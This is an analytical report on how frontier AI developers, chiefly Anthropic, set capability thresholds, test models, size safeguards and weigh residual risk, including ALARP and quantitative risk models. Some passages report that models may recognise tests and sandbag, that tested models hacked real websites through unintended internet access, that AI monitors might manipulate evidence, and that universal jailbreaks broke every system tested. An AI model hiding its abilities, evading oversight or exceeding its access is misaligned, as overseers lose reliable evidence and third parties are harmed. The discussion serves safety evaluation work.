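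Anthropic's reason about weapons is more convincing than its reason about AI research, since a jailbreak that spreads online could reach far more people than a stolen file that needs expensive computers to run. DeepMind recommends stronger security for models that accelerate research because a thief could use them to build more powerful ones, and OpenAI requires strict security at its High level for self-improvement. Anthropic now recommends that, once AI can automate research or dramatically accelerate it, developers protect their models even against top-tier states and malicious insiders with the highest level of access. But the 2025 standard had to suffice for every model between the two research thresholds, from one that could replace an entry-level researcher to one just short of dramatically accelerating AI progress, and a model near the top of that range would be worth stealing.

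## From test results to an assessed level of risk

A capability threshold works only if the developer can tell whether a model has reached it. Developers can't test this directly for biological weapons, because they can't let a group of novices try to build one. Instead, they weigh several kinds of indirect evidence together. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is a good early example because the company published many of the numbers in the model's system card, a long document on its tests.

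### From a threat model to a test score

The threat model comes first because it determines which abilities testers look for. In the system card, Anthropic starts from the attacker in its CBRN-3 weapons threshold, who has only basic technical training. The company concentrated on biology, where a pandemic could do the most damage. It ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and relied on the US government's nuclear security agency, which shares only high-level results.

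According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), biosecurity specialists advised the company that AI would contribute to such attacks mostly by helping with slow processes that require repeated questions. The testers therefore set long, multi-step tasks and paid less attention to single facts that anyone can look up. They counted only help beyond what the tools of 2023 offered.

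Automated capability tests are the easiest evidence to collect. Some consist of exam questions on virology or laboratory methods, while in others the model carries out a multi-stage job with software tools. Two long virology tasks required Claude Opus 4 to design a workflow and write the laboratory protocols, and it had to get every subtask right. Anthropic treated a score below 50 per cent as ruling out the dangerous ability, a score above 80 per cent as a sign that the model had it, and a score in between as a reason for more testing. Given five attempts at each task, Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on the first and 72 per cent on the second. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 55 and 64 per cent.

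### What people could do with the model

A high score does not show that a novice could use the answers. A human uplift trial tests this by comparing people who attempt a task with a model to people who attempt it without one. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten outside contractors up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a list of the key steps.

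| Group | Average score | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had concluded that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower threshold, and every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic still judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out the danger.

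That caution was sensible, because the ratio depends heavily on the few people in the control group. If they had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift of almost 2.9 times. The ratio also could not have reached the upper line, because with the controls at 25 per cent, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. This may be why Anthropic set an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.

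Building a weapon also takes more than a written plan. Anthropic called text-based trials much weaker stand-ins for the real world, where attackers need materials, practical skill and persistence. These trials may therefore overstate the danger, but they may also understate it, since a real group could question the model for months.

Expert probing fills some of the gaps. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days in long conversations with Opus 4, looking for obstacles that it could help an attacker overcome. They had no pass mark and instead judged whether releasing the model without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They found that it substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Other outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model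 they had tested before. Specialists, unlike a fixed exam, can follow up on a surprising answer, but another team might have reached a different verdict.

All of this evidence understates the risk if a determined user can get more out of the model than the testers did. Developers therefore try to draw out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation. Where it could, Anthropic tested a version without refusal training, because a model that refuses to answer scores as low as one that can't. It also let the model reason at length, gave it search tools and biology software, and rewrote prompts after studying the failures. On one of the virology tasks, though, the finished models did better than the versions without safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

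The last step, from ability to risk, is the least certain. Anthropic said it was not sure how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. The experts it surveyed generally agreed that hands-on laboratory skill matters, but some thought people exaggerate it as a barrier, which would mean that a model that can only give advice is more dangerous than it appears.

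### "Cannot rule it out"

Testers can rule out a dangerous ability by showing that the model fails at something any dangerous model could do. To rule the ability in, they must show that the model reliably succeeds at realistic tasks, which usually requires a trial with people. Ruling out takes far fewer resources, and most of Anthropic's tests served that purpose. Doing well on these tests does not show that a model is dangerous, because it may know all the virology in the exam and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.

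As models improve, simple tests stop giving a clear answer. Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. If a developer waited for proof of danger before strengthening its safeguards, it would be selling the model in the meantime, and the proof might come from an attack. For this reason, Anthropic's policy has since October 2024 required the stronger safeguards unless the company can show that they are unnecessary.

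The rule can lead a developer to apply needless safeguards, because poor tests may leave it unable to rule out an ability that the model lacks. This gives developers a reason to build better tests, but also a reason to accept weak evidence that a model is safe.

Anthropic made part of its decision about Opus 4 before it had the test results. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had stayed below the ASL-3 threshold but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After launching that model, Anthropic decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protection even if it had not yet established that the model needed it. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were necessary, and it expected to need practice in running them. The tests of Opus 4 allowed Anthropic to rule out the next level, ASL-4, and the company kept the option of returning the model to ASL-2 if further testing showed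 it was below that threshold for ASL-3.

Anthropic could not have decided either model's status from the scores alone. Opus 4 scored above the 80 per cent threshold on one virology task, yet Anthropic said only that it could not rule out the ability. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle range on both tasks, but Anthropic still released it under the weaker ASL-2 standard, citing its lower uplift and Deloitte's finding that it was clearly weaker than Opus 4. The uplift trial had used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the finished one. Both decisions are defensible, but a reader cannot reconstruct the overall judgement behind them from the published thresholds.

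The threat model also shaped the safeguards. At first, the new classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks that would give an attacker a long chain of useful answers, and accepted that isolated facts might get through. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights from theft. One limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief copying the very large weights file would need longer and be easier to catch.

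### Safety margins

A test measures what a model can do on the day of the test. Afterwards, the developer trains the model further, and users find ways to make it more capable. A safety margin between the test result and the threshold allows for these gains and for errors in the test.

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger level, and for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months. Effective compute combines the amount of computing that goes into a model with the efficiency of the training methods, so a method that gets the same result from a third of the computing counts as a tripling. A model with a sixfold buffer could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level.

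Showing that the buffer existed was difficult. Testers would have had to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do, and nobody knew how to do that with confidence. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that staff had relied on past observations and rough predictions instead. The company considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but it warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

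In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. The July 2026 version of the policy sets neither a fourfold trigger nor a six-month interval. Anthropic now assesses risk in reports every three to six months, and does a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

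It was reasonable to drop a number that nobody could verify, because a false margin is worse than an admitted guess. But outsiders will find it much harder to check whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold than to check a margin of six times. The change also removed the margin just as it was becoming more important, since models cover a fixed distance to a threshold in half the time when progress is twice as fast.

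### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's highest threshold for AI research concerns such a doubling. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

For the second case, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate. Its policy gives an example in which the computing used for training triples in a year and better methods make that computing three times as effective, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). By the same arithmetic, progress at one and a half times the normal rate would mean 27-fold growth.

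This standard is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose that AI improves only the methods, while computing supply still triples each year. For growth to reach 81-fold, methods would have to improve 27-fold, or three ordinary years of improvement in one. Research on methods would therefore have to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

The doubled rate must exceed both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

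Anthropic arrived at this definition in stages during 2026. On 10 February, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a rewritten policy that referred to compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could take that to mean twice the progress or twice the productivity per researcher. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress. On its website, it called this a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

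The July revision narrowed the threshold. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, and AI tools keep it at the usual pace, then AI has doubled the rate of progress, but the pace has not risen. The July wording excludes this case. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI at a growing pace, and a steady pace gives little reason to expect that.

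The argument is sound, but the new wording took effect at an awkward time, on 8 July, one week before the date as of which Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects any leading developer to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. thezvi thinks a company that makes rules in advance should accept some disadvantage to keep them, even after it has come to think them mistaken. Whatever Anthropic's motive for narrowing the definition, it was soon above the threshold anyway.

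### Met on expectation

In the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In the policy's example, that would be 76-fold growth a year instead of 81-fold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

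Anthropic announced in documents for its planned share sale that it had crossed the threshold. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

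One day earlier, Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. METR (2026), which tested the model before its release, also thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research. The system card is compatible with the filing because it covers only one model, while the filing is about where a series of models is heading.

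It makes sense to count expected progress toward this threshold, because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. A company that waited for the scores would strengthen its safeguards late, while a forecast can give it time to prepare. Anthropic used the same logic in its ASL-3 decision, when it acted before it was sure the model needed stronger safeguards.

However, a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test. The filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or the date. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic had them redacted from the public assessment. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors and the public learned that the company believed it had met its highest research threshold, but not why.

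Meeting the threshold does not stop development under the current policy. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' tendencies, and it wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than participants in its bug bounty programmes. In November it said it was still evaluating what crossing the threshold implied.

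### Tests that stop working

A test is saturated when models score so well that the test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. One virology exam was saturated by the time of Opus 4. Experts average 22.1 per cent on it, and the older Sonnet 3.7 had already scored higher. Saturation is worst for rule-out tests, because a test that every new model passes can no longer rule anything out.

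By 2026 the problem had spread to tests of autonomy. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated when the company assessed Claude Opus 4.6. The remaining evidence included a survey of Anthropic's own staff on whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR had doubts about the survey and noted that one respondent had never directly answered the question. The respondents were also judging a tool that they had helped to build and used every day.

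METR (2026) said in May that, based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of such reports was informative only because Anthropic had already released the model, so this kind of evidence can't help a company decide whether to release a model or assess the risk of one it never releases.

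Different measures can also show different amounts of progress for the same model. The August report covered an internal system called Model 2, which the company does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). As thezvi points out, Model 2 was ahead on a broad index of ability by only about a month's normal progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent against 50.3 for Mythos 5, a much larger gain. An assessor who relied on the broad index would have missed most of the change that mattered for the research threshold.

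Models may also recognise when someone is testing them, which is a harder problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that detects a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do worse on a dangerous task. Deliberate failure undermines the logic of ruling out a capability, which assumes that a model fails because it lacks the ability. Better elicitation helps when a prompt is poorly chosen, but it may not reveal abilities that a model is hiding.

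Anthropic argued in the report that a model's awareness of being tested only partly weakens its tests for misalignment. thezvi replied that it weakens them far more if the model really is dangerously misaligned. This objection is convincing, because such a model has the most reason to behave well during a test, which makes good results least reliable for the models the tests are meant to detect.

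Testers can also lose track of their own experiments. According to thezvi, Anthropic ran an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Automated monitoring may not solve the problem, because the monitors are AI systems too. Anthropic's policy warns that once models do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, they may be able to manipulate the evidence.

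In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that recent cybersecurity incidents were the reason. According to thezvi, the main argument in Anthropic's report still supported a "very low" rating, but Anthropic chose the higher one because it had become less certain of that argument.

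## Deciding how much mitigation is enough

To decide how strong its safeguards have to be, a developer needs a risk tolerance as well as a risk rating such as "low". The tolerance is the highest level of risk that a developer or regulator will accept, expressed in words or as a probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that company frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Without a figure, it is hard for a company to show that it has reduced a risk enough, even when it can show a reduction.

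### The residual-risk calculation

Residual risk is the unmitigated risk multiplied by the share of it that the safeguards fail to stop. Under proportionate mitigation, it must not exceed the tolerance divided by a safety margin:

unmitigated risk × share not stopped ≤ tolerance ÷ safety margin

In a hypothetical example, a model without safeguards has a 1 in 500 chance per year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack, and its developer will accept a chance of 1 in 10,000. The accepted risk is a twentieth of the unmitigated risk, so the safeguards must reduce the risk by 95 per cent. If the developer doubts its own estimates and wants a fivefold margin, the target falls to 1 in 50,000, and the safeguards must reduce the risk by 99 per cent.

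A single safeguard will rarely be that good, so developers use several. Suppose refusal training stops 90 per cent of the risk and a separate filter stops 90 per cent of what remains. Then 1 per cent of the risk remains, which just meets the stricter target.

This works only if the two layers fail independently. If the developer trained both on the same examples, a type of request missing from those examples may get past both. Suppose the layers fail together 2 per cent of the time. The share not stopped is then about 3 per cent, which is that 2 per cent plus 1 per cent of the other 98. The residual risk is still within the tolerance, but most of the margin is gone.

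| Safeguards (invented figures) | Share not stopped | Residual risk per year | Within 1 in 10,000? | Within 1 in 50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 in 500 | No | No |
| One layer | 10% | 1 in 5,000 | No | No |
| Two independent layers | 1% | 1 in 50,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Two layers, 2% chance of joint failure | 3% | About 1 in 17,000 | Yes | No |
| Three layers, 2% chance of joint failure | 2.1% | About 1 in 24,000 | Yes | No |

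The last row assumes that the third layer has the same weakness as the other two. Adding that layer barely helps, because the share of attempts that get through can't fall below the chance that all the layers fail at once. The developer would do better with a different kind of safeguard, such as identity checks on customers, than with another filter.

The share also has to refer to attackers, not single requests. If a filter stops 90 per cent of requests and each try is independent, an attacker who can try 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one request through. With a filter that stops 99 per cent, the chance is still 18 per cent. If the developer keeps the weaker filter but closes an account after three blocked requests, the chance is 27 per cent, provided the attacker cannot open another account. Account controls can therefore reduce this chance nearly as much as a filter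 that lets through a tenth as many requests.

Finally, the developer has to add up the risks from the different routes to harm. If a tenth of the risk in the example comes from theft of the model's weights, that part alone is 1 in 5,000 per year, which is twice the tolerance, and filtering customers' requests does not reduce it.

### Paired risk and control indicators

A developer cannot directly measure an unmitigated risk of 1 in 500, so it needs measurable substitutes for the terms in the calculation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, proposes choosing them by translating a risk tolerance into pairs of thresholds. One threshold in each pair applies to a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. The other applies to a key control indicator, which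 measures how well the safeguards work, for example by counting the conversations per month in which users get round them.

One example, labelled as fictional, uses Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. If a model solves 60 per cent of the tasks, the developer must protect it at RAND's third security level to keep the yearly chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1 per cent.

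Any two of unmitigated risk, risk tolerance and safeguard effectiveness determine the third. In the invented example above, the unmitigated risk and the tolerance meant that the safeguards had to be 95 per cent effective. A developer can also use its safeguards and tolerance to calculate the highest unmitigated risk it can accept. If the best safeguards it can build are 95 per cent effective and its tolerance is 1 in 10,000, it cannot go ahead with any model whose unmitigated risk is above 1 in 500. Campos and colleagues think this approach is more realistic, because developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks and can mainly vary how capable their models are. They say a developer that cannot reach the required control threshold should pause development.

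Companies' existing if-then rules are structured like SaferAI's scheme but lack a risk tolerance. SaferAI's scheme also covers indicators outside the company. If criminals begin to use language models much more often, the same model becomes more dangerous and may need stronger safeguards, even though its test scores have not changed.

The scheme treats the risk tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among different abilities. A company that wants a very good programming model could allot more of the budget to cyberattack risk and less to weapons risk. This is flexible, but a company may be tempted to use the whole budget, since the scheme doesn't reward it for staying well below the limit.

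For the most capable models, the matching controls may not exist yet. Once a model could plainly cause great harm, the developer needs positive evidence that it will not. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a process that could provide such strong assurance for large language models.

### Measuring how strong a safeguard is

The share of risk that safeguards remove is as hard to establish as the risk without them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, its members test each safeguard separately, which makes faults easier to locate, and then test them all together, because safeguards that work well alone can fail in combination. For a filter, the basic measures are recall, the share of dangerous content it catches, and precision, the share of flagged content that is dangerous.

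Tests of the whole system rely mostly on people who try to defeat it. A company's own red team knows how the system works but may share the blind spots of the colleagues who built it. Specialist firms bring experience of testing other developers' models. A bug bounty programme pays anyone who finds a way round the safeguards, on terms the company sets in advance. An unclaimed bounty is reassuring only if the prize was large enough to interest capable people. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, so that the results err on the side of caution. Developers may also keep measuring how well the safeguards work after release, because attackers learn new ways round them.

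Testers succeed in most red-teaming of this kind, so a pass-or-fail result is not very informative. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading models, records how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The newer model required about 40 times as much expert effort before testers found a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological misuse. A separate UK government statement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the increase as going from minutes to several hours.

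A 40-fold improvement in half a year is impressive, but a determined group would spend more than several hours on a weapon. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and biological misuse is among the areas developers defend best. Protection varied widely by company, type of request and whether the weights were public. However, the measure counts a safeguard as broken once the model complies, even though its answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

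For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to pay to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for less than $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that some developers already use, so a company that fell below it could not easily argue that the measures are impractical.

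To convert the hours and dollars needed to break a safeguard into the share of attackers it stops, a developer has to estimate who the attackers are. If experts judge that nine in ten would-be attackers would give up, or lack the skill, before completing ten hours of expert work, a safeguard that takes ten hours to break stops roughly 90 per cent of them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate this by surveying experts on attackers' resources and persistence. The conversion fails if the first person to succeed publishes the method, because everyone after that needs only minutes. How quickly the developer notices and repairs the break may then matter more than how long the first one took.

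### What over-restriction costs

A developer can nearly always stop more attackers by blocking more requests, but most of the people affected are legitimate users. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that filters with high recall often refuse harmless questions and slow the service down. Because nearly all requests are harmless, even a small error rate affects many people.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model receives 10 million biology questions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest will stop 99 dangerous questions and about 50,000 harmless ones a day. A stricter setting that catches 99.9 per cent and wrongly blocks 2 per cent will let through a tenth as many dangerous questions, but block another 150,000 harmless ones a day. That may be a good exchange for a model that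 could help to start a pandemic, but if the model only repeats what textbooks contain, the stricter setting would inconvenience biologists without making anyone safer.

Removing dangerous material from the training data has a similar drawback. Knowledge of pathogens is useful for developing vaccines as well as weapons, and knowledge of software flaws helps people fix them as well as exploit them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all such material would make models much worse at legitimate work.

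Developers can reduce these drawbacks without accepting more risk if they treat users differently. A company can give verified medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions and keep the strict filter for everyone else. It can also match its response to the strength of its suspicion, checking doubtful requests more closely and blocking clearly harmful ones. However, identity checks take time and monitoring intrudes on privacy.

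### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed risk ceiling gives no guidance on how to weigh the burden of mitigation against its benefit. A developer above the ceiling must do more however great the burden, while one just below it may stop. Under British safety regulation, the duty to reduce risk continues below the ceiling until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The rule is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Its best-known definition comes from the 1949 court case *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The court required a mine owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has done enough when the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

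HSE later combined this test with upper and lower limits. According to the European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, HSE published a document on nuclear power stations in 1988 to move away from the idea that things are either safe or unsafe, and other industries and regulators then adopted the approach. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, traces the three regions of risk to the 1992 edition of that document. Risk in the top region is unacceptable, risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable, and an operator may run a risk in the middle region only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

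Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the UK nuclear industry's limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In the hundredfold range between these limits, how much more the operator must do to reduce the risk depends on cost.

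UKOPA (2006), the association of British pipeline operators, presented the steps in slides at a meeting. The operator lists the practicable measures, estimates how much risk each would remove and what it would cost, and puts a value on the harm averted. It then chooses a disproportion factor, and may decline a measure only if the cost is at least that many times the benefit. According to the slides, this factor is rarely above about 30. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an operator must also subtract from the cost any savings the measure brings it.

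The test might apply to the invented model as follows. Two independent layers have reduced the risk of an attack to 1 in 50,000 per year, and an attack would cost society $200 billion. A further measure would halve the risk to 1 in 100,000, averting an average of $2 million of harm per year. It would cost $8 million, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. With a disproportion factor of ten, the developer would have to adopt it unless it cost more than $20 million.

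This rule would fill two gaps in the Seoul commitments, which impose no duty below the threshold and include no check on needless restrictions. Under ALARP, developers must still make cheap improvements when risk is in the middle region, but they face no pressure to add more when it is in the bottom region. The factor is also deliberately weighted towards protection, which suits a field where too little mitigation is a more serious error than too much.

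The test has critics even in Britain. Koessler and colleagues cite complaints that it is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. *Legislation and proportionality*, in the trade publication Safety and Health Practitioner, questions its legal basis, noting that the 1949 case was a personal injury claim, not a criminal prosecution, and predated the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, under which HSE now applies the test.

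In AI, the harder problem is that much of the sacrifice is lost usefulness. An engineer can get a price for a stronger pipe, but nobody can easily price 150,000 refused questions, some of which might have led to a new drug. A developer that estimates both the risk and the sacrifice could exaggerate the sacrifice until almost any measure looked disproportionate. An identifiable person should therefore be accountable for the judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, describes how this works in other safety-critical fields, where developers document each action they take on a residual risk and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it.

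### SaferAI's quantitative risk models

All of these methods need an estimate of the unmitigated risk, and SaferAI has tried to produce one from test scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Their product is the expected damage per year.

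In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts per year. Each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $20 million per year. If AI lets each group make 15 attempts and doubles its chance of success, the expected damage rises to $60 million. Separating these factors shows where the increase comes from and which safeguards might reduce it. A limit on heavy use could reduce the number of attempts, and a filter on technical help could reduce the chance of success.

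The researchers first estimate each factor for attackers without AI, using past incidents and threat intelligence. Then they ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess and a range. A computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from these ranges and multiplies the values together, which yields a spread of possible damage.

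*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. The study found no general rule about whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase.

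Estimating one scenario with this method takes $10,000 and eight weeks of work with nine experts, according to SaferAI's summary for a general audience, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. The team could afford that for only one scenario and used language models as simulated experts for the others. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts were close to the human ones on probabilities but gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage. The gap grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. In safety work, lower estimates of risk are less cautious, although Murray and colleagues call these "more conservative".

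The risk models have other weaknesses, most of which SaferAI itself lists. They treat the factors as independent and assume that defences stay the same while attackers improve. Nobody had yet compared their results with real incidents. The estimates also become less precise as AI systems become more capable, which is when a developer would most need them.

### The dispute over numbers

Researchers disagree about what risk estimates are useful for. Koessler and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, take a middle position. They want companies to define risk thresholds (limits on the likelihood and severity of harm) and use them to help set capability thresholds. A company would state how much risk is too much, model the routes to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would cross the limit. In day-to-day decisions, staff would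 still rely mainly on the capability threshold, because they can test for it more reliably.

One argument for risk thresholds is that capability thresholds don't account for how likely harm is. A company that considers only whether a capability could cause a disaster may set its threshold too low. It may also accept far more risk from hacking than from weapons without noticing, since the two capability thresholds have no common unit. Setting a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a finished model, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

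Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk is hard to estimate reliably. Severe AI incidents are rare, so estimates depend on risk models and expert opinion. Companies know what their systems can do, but governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A strict risk limit would also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates, which they could do because the process is subjective. One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest is to have separate assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. Until estimates improve, they would use a breached risk threshold to trigger a report to the board or regulator, or further tests, but not as the sole basis for a decision.

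Others want companies to rely more on numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. SaferAI rightly argues in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that companies can easily reinterpret or revise a qualitative threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Using numbers only partly solves this problem. Anthropic's threshold for automated research already included a number, a doubling of the rate of progress, and in July 2026 the company changed what counted towards it.

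The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The comparison shows that risks can be estimated without past disasters, though not that the estimates would be accurate. Insurers also lose their own money if they set the price too low, whereas most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the AI company.

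Even SaferAI's researchers advise against using the exact figures from their cyber risk models for decisions at present. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubts the method itself, and would expect better results from showing experts the AI model and asking them directly how much damage it will do. Multiplying many small estimates leaves out effects that could change the answer completely. For example, if attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them, and if losses grow, defenders will spend more. Experts who agree on each step but disagree on the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers' choice of risk model hides that disagreement.

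SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It admitted that it does not know whether the gain from narrow questions remains after the estimates are multiplied, and it hopes to compare both approaches. The critic seems right about the total, since a model with fixed defences and independent factors cannot capture a contest between attackers and defenders. SaferAI has the stronger argument about mitigation, because a single overall figure does not show which step to block.

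Both sides cite nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and in 1979 the commission partly rejected its findings. Yet the study had identified seemingly minor faults as a main source of danger, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with faults of that kind. US regulators now use a benchmark of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor-year. The example is encouraging, but there is a large difference between equipment that fails by accident and an attacker who looks for the weakest safeguard.

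Suppose the estimate of 1 in 500 for the invented model could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. To meet the tolerance, the safeguards would need to stop only half of the risk if the true figure is 1 in 5,000, but 99.5 per cent if it is 1 in 50. At 1 in 50, the two independent layers that satisfied a fivefold margin would leave a risk of 1 in 5,000, double what the developer accepts. Developers can still use estimates this rough to rule out a plan that misses the target by a factor of 100 and to find which assumption needs more testing, but not to justify releasing a model that passes by a factor of two. The position of Koessler and colleagues therefore seems about right for now, provided that companies publish their estimates so that others can find the errors.

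### Who should set the tolerance

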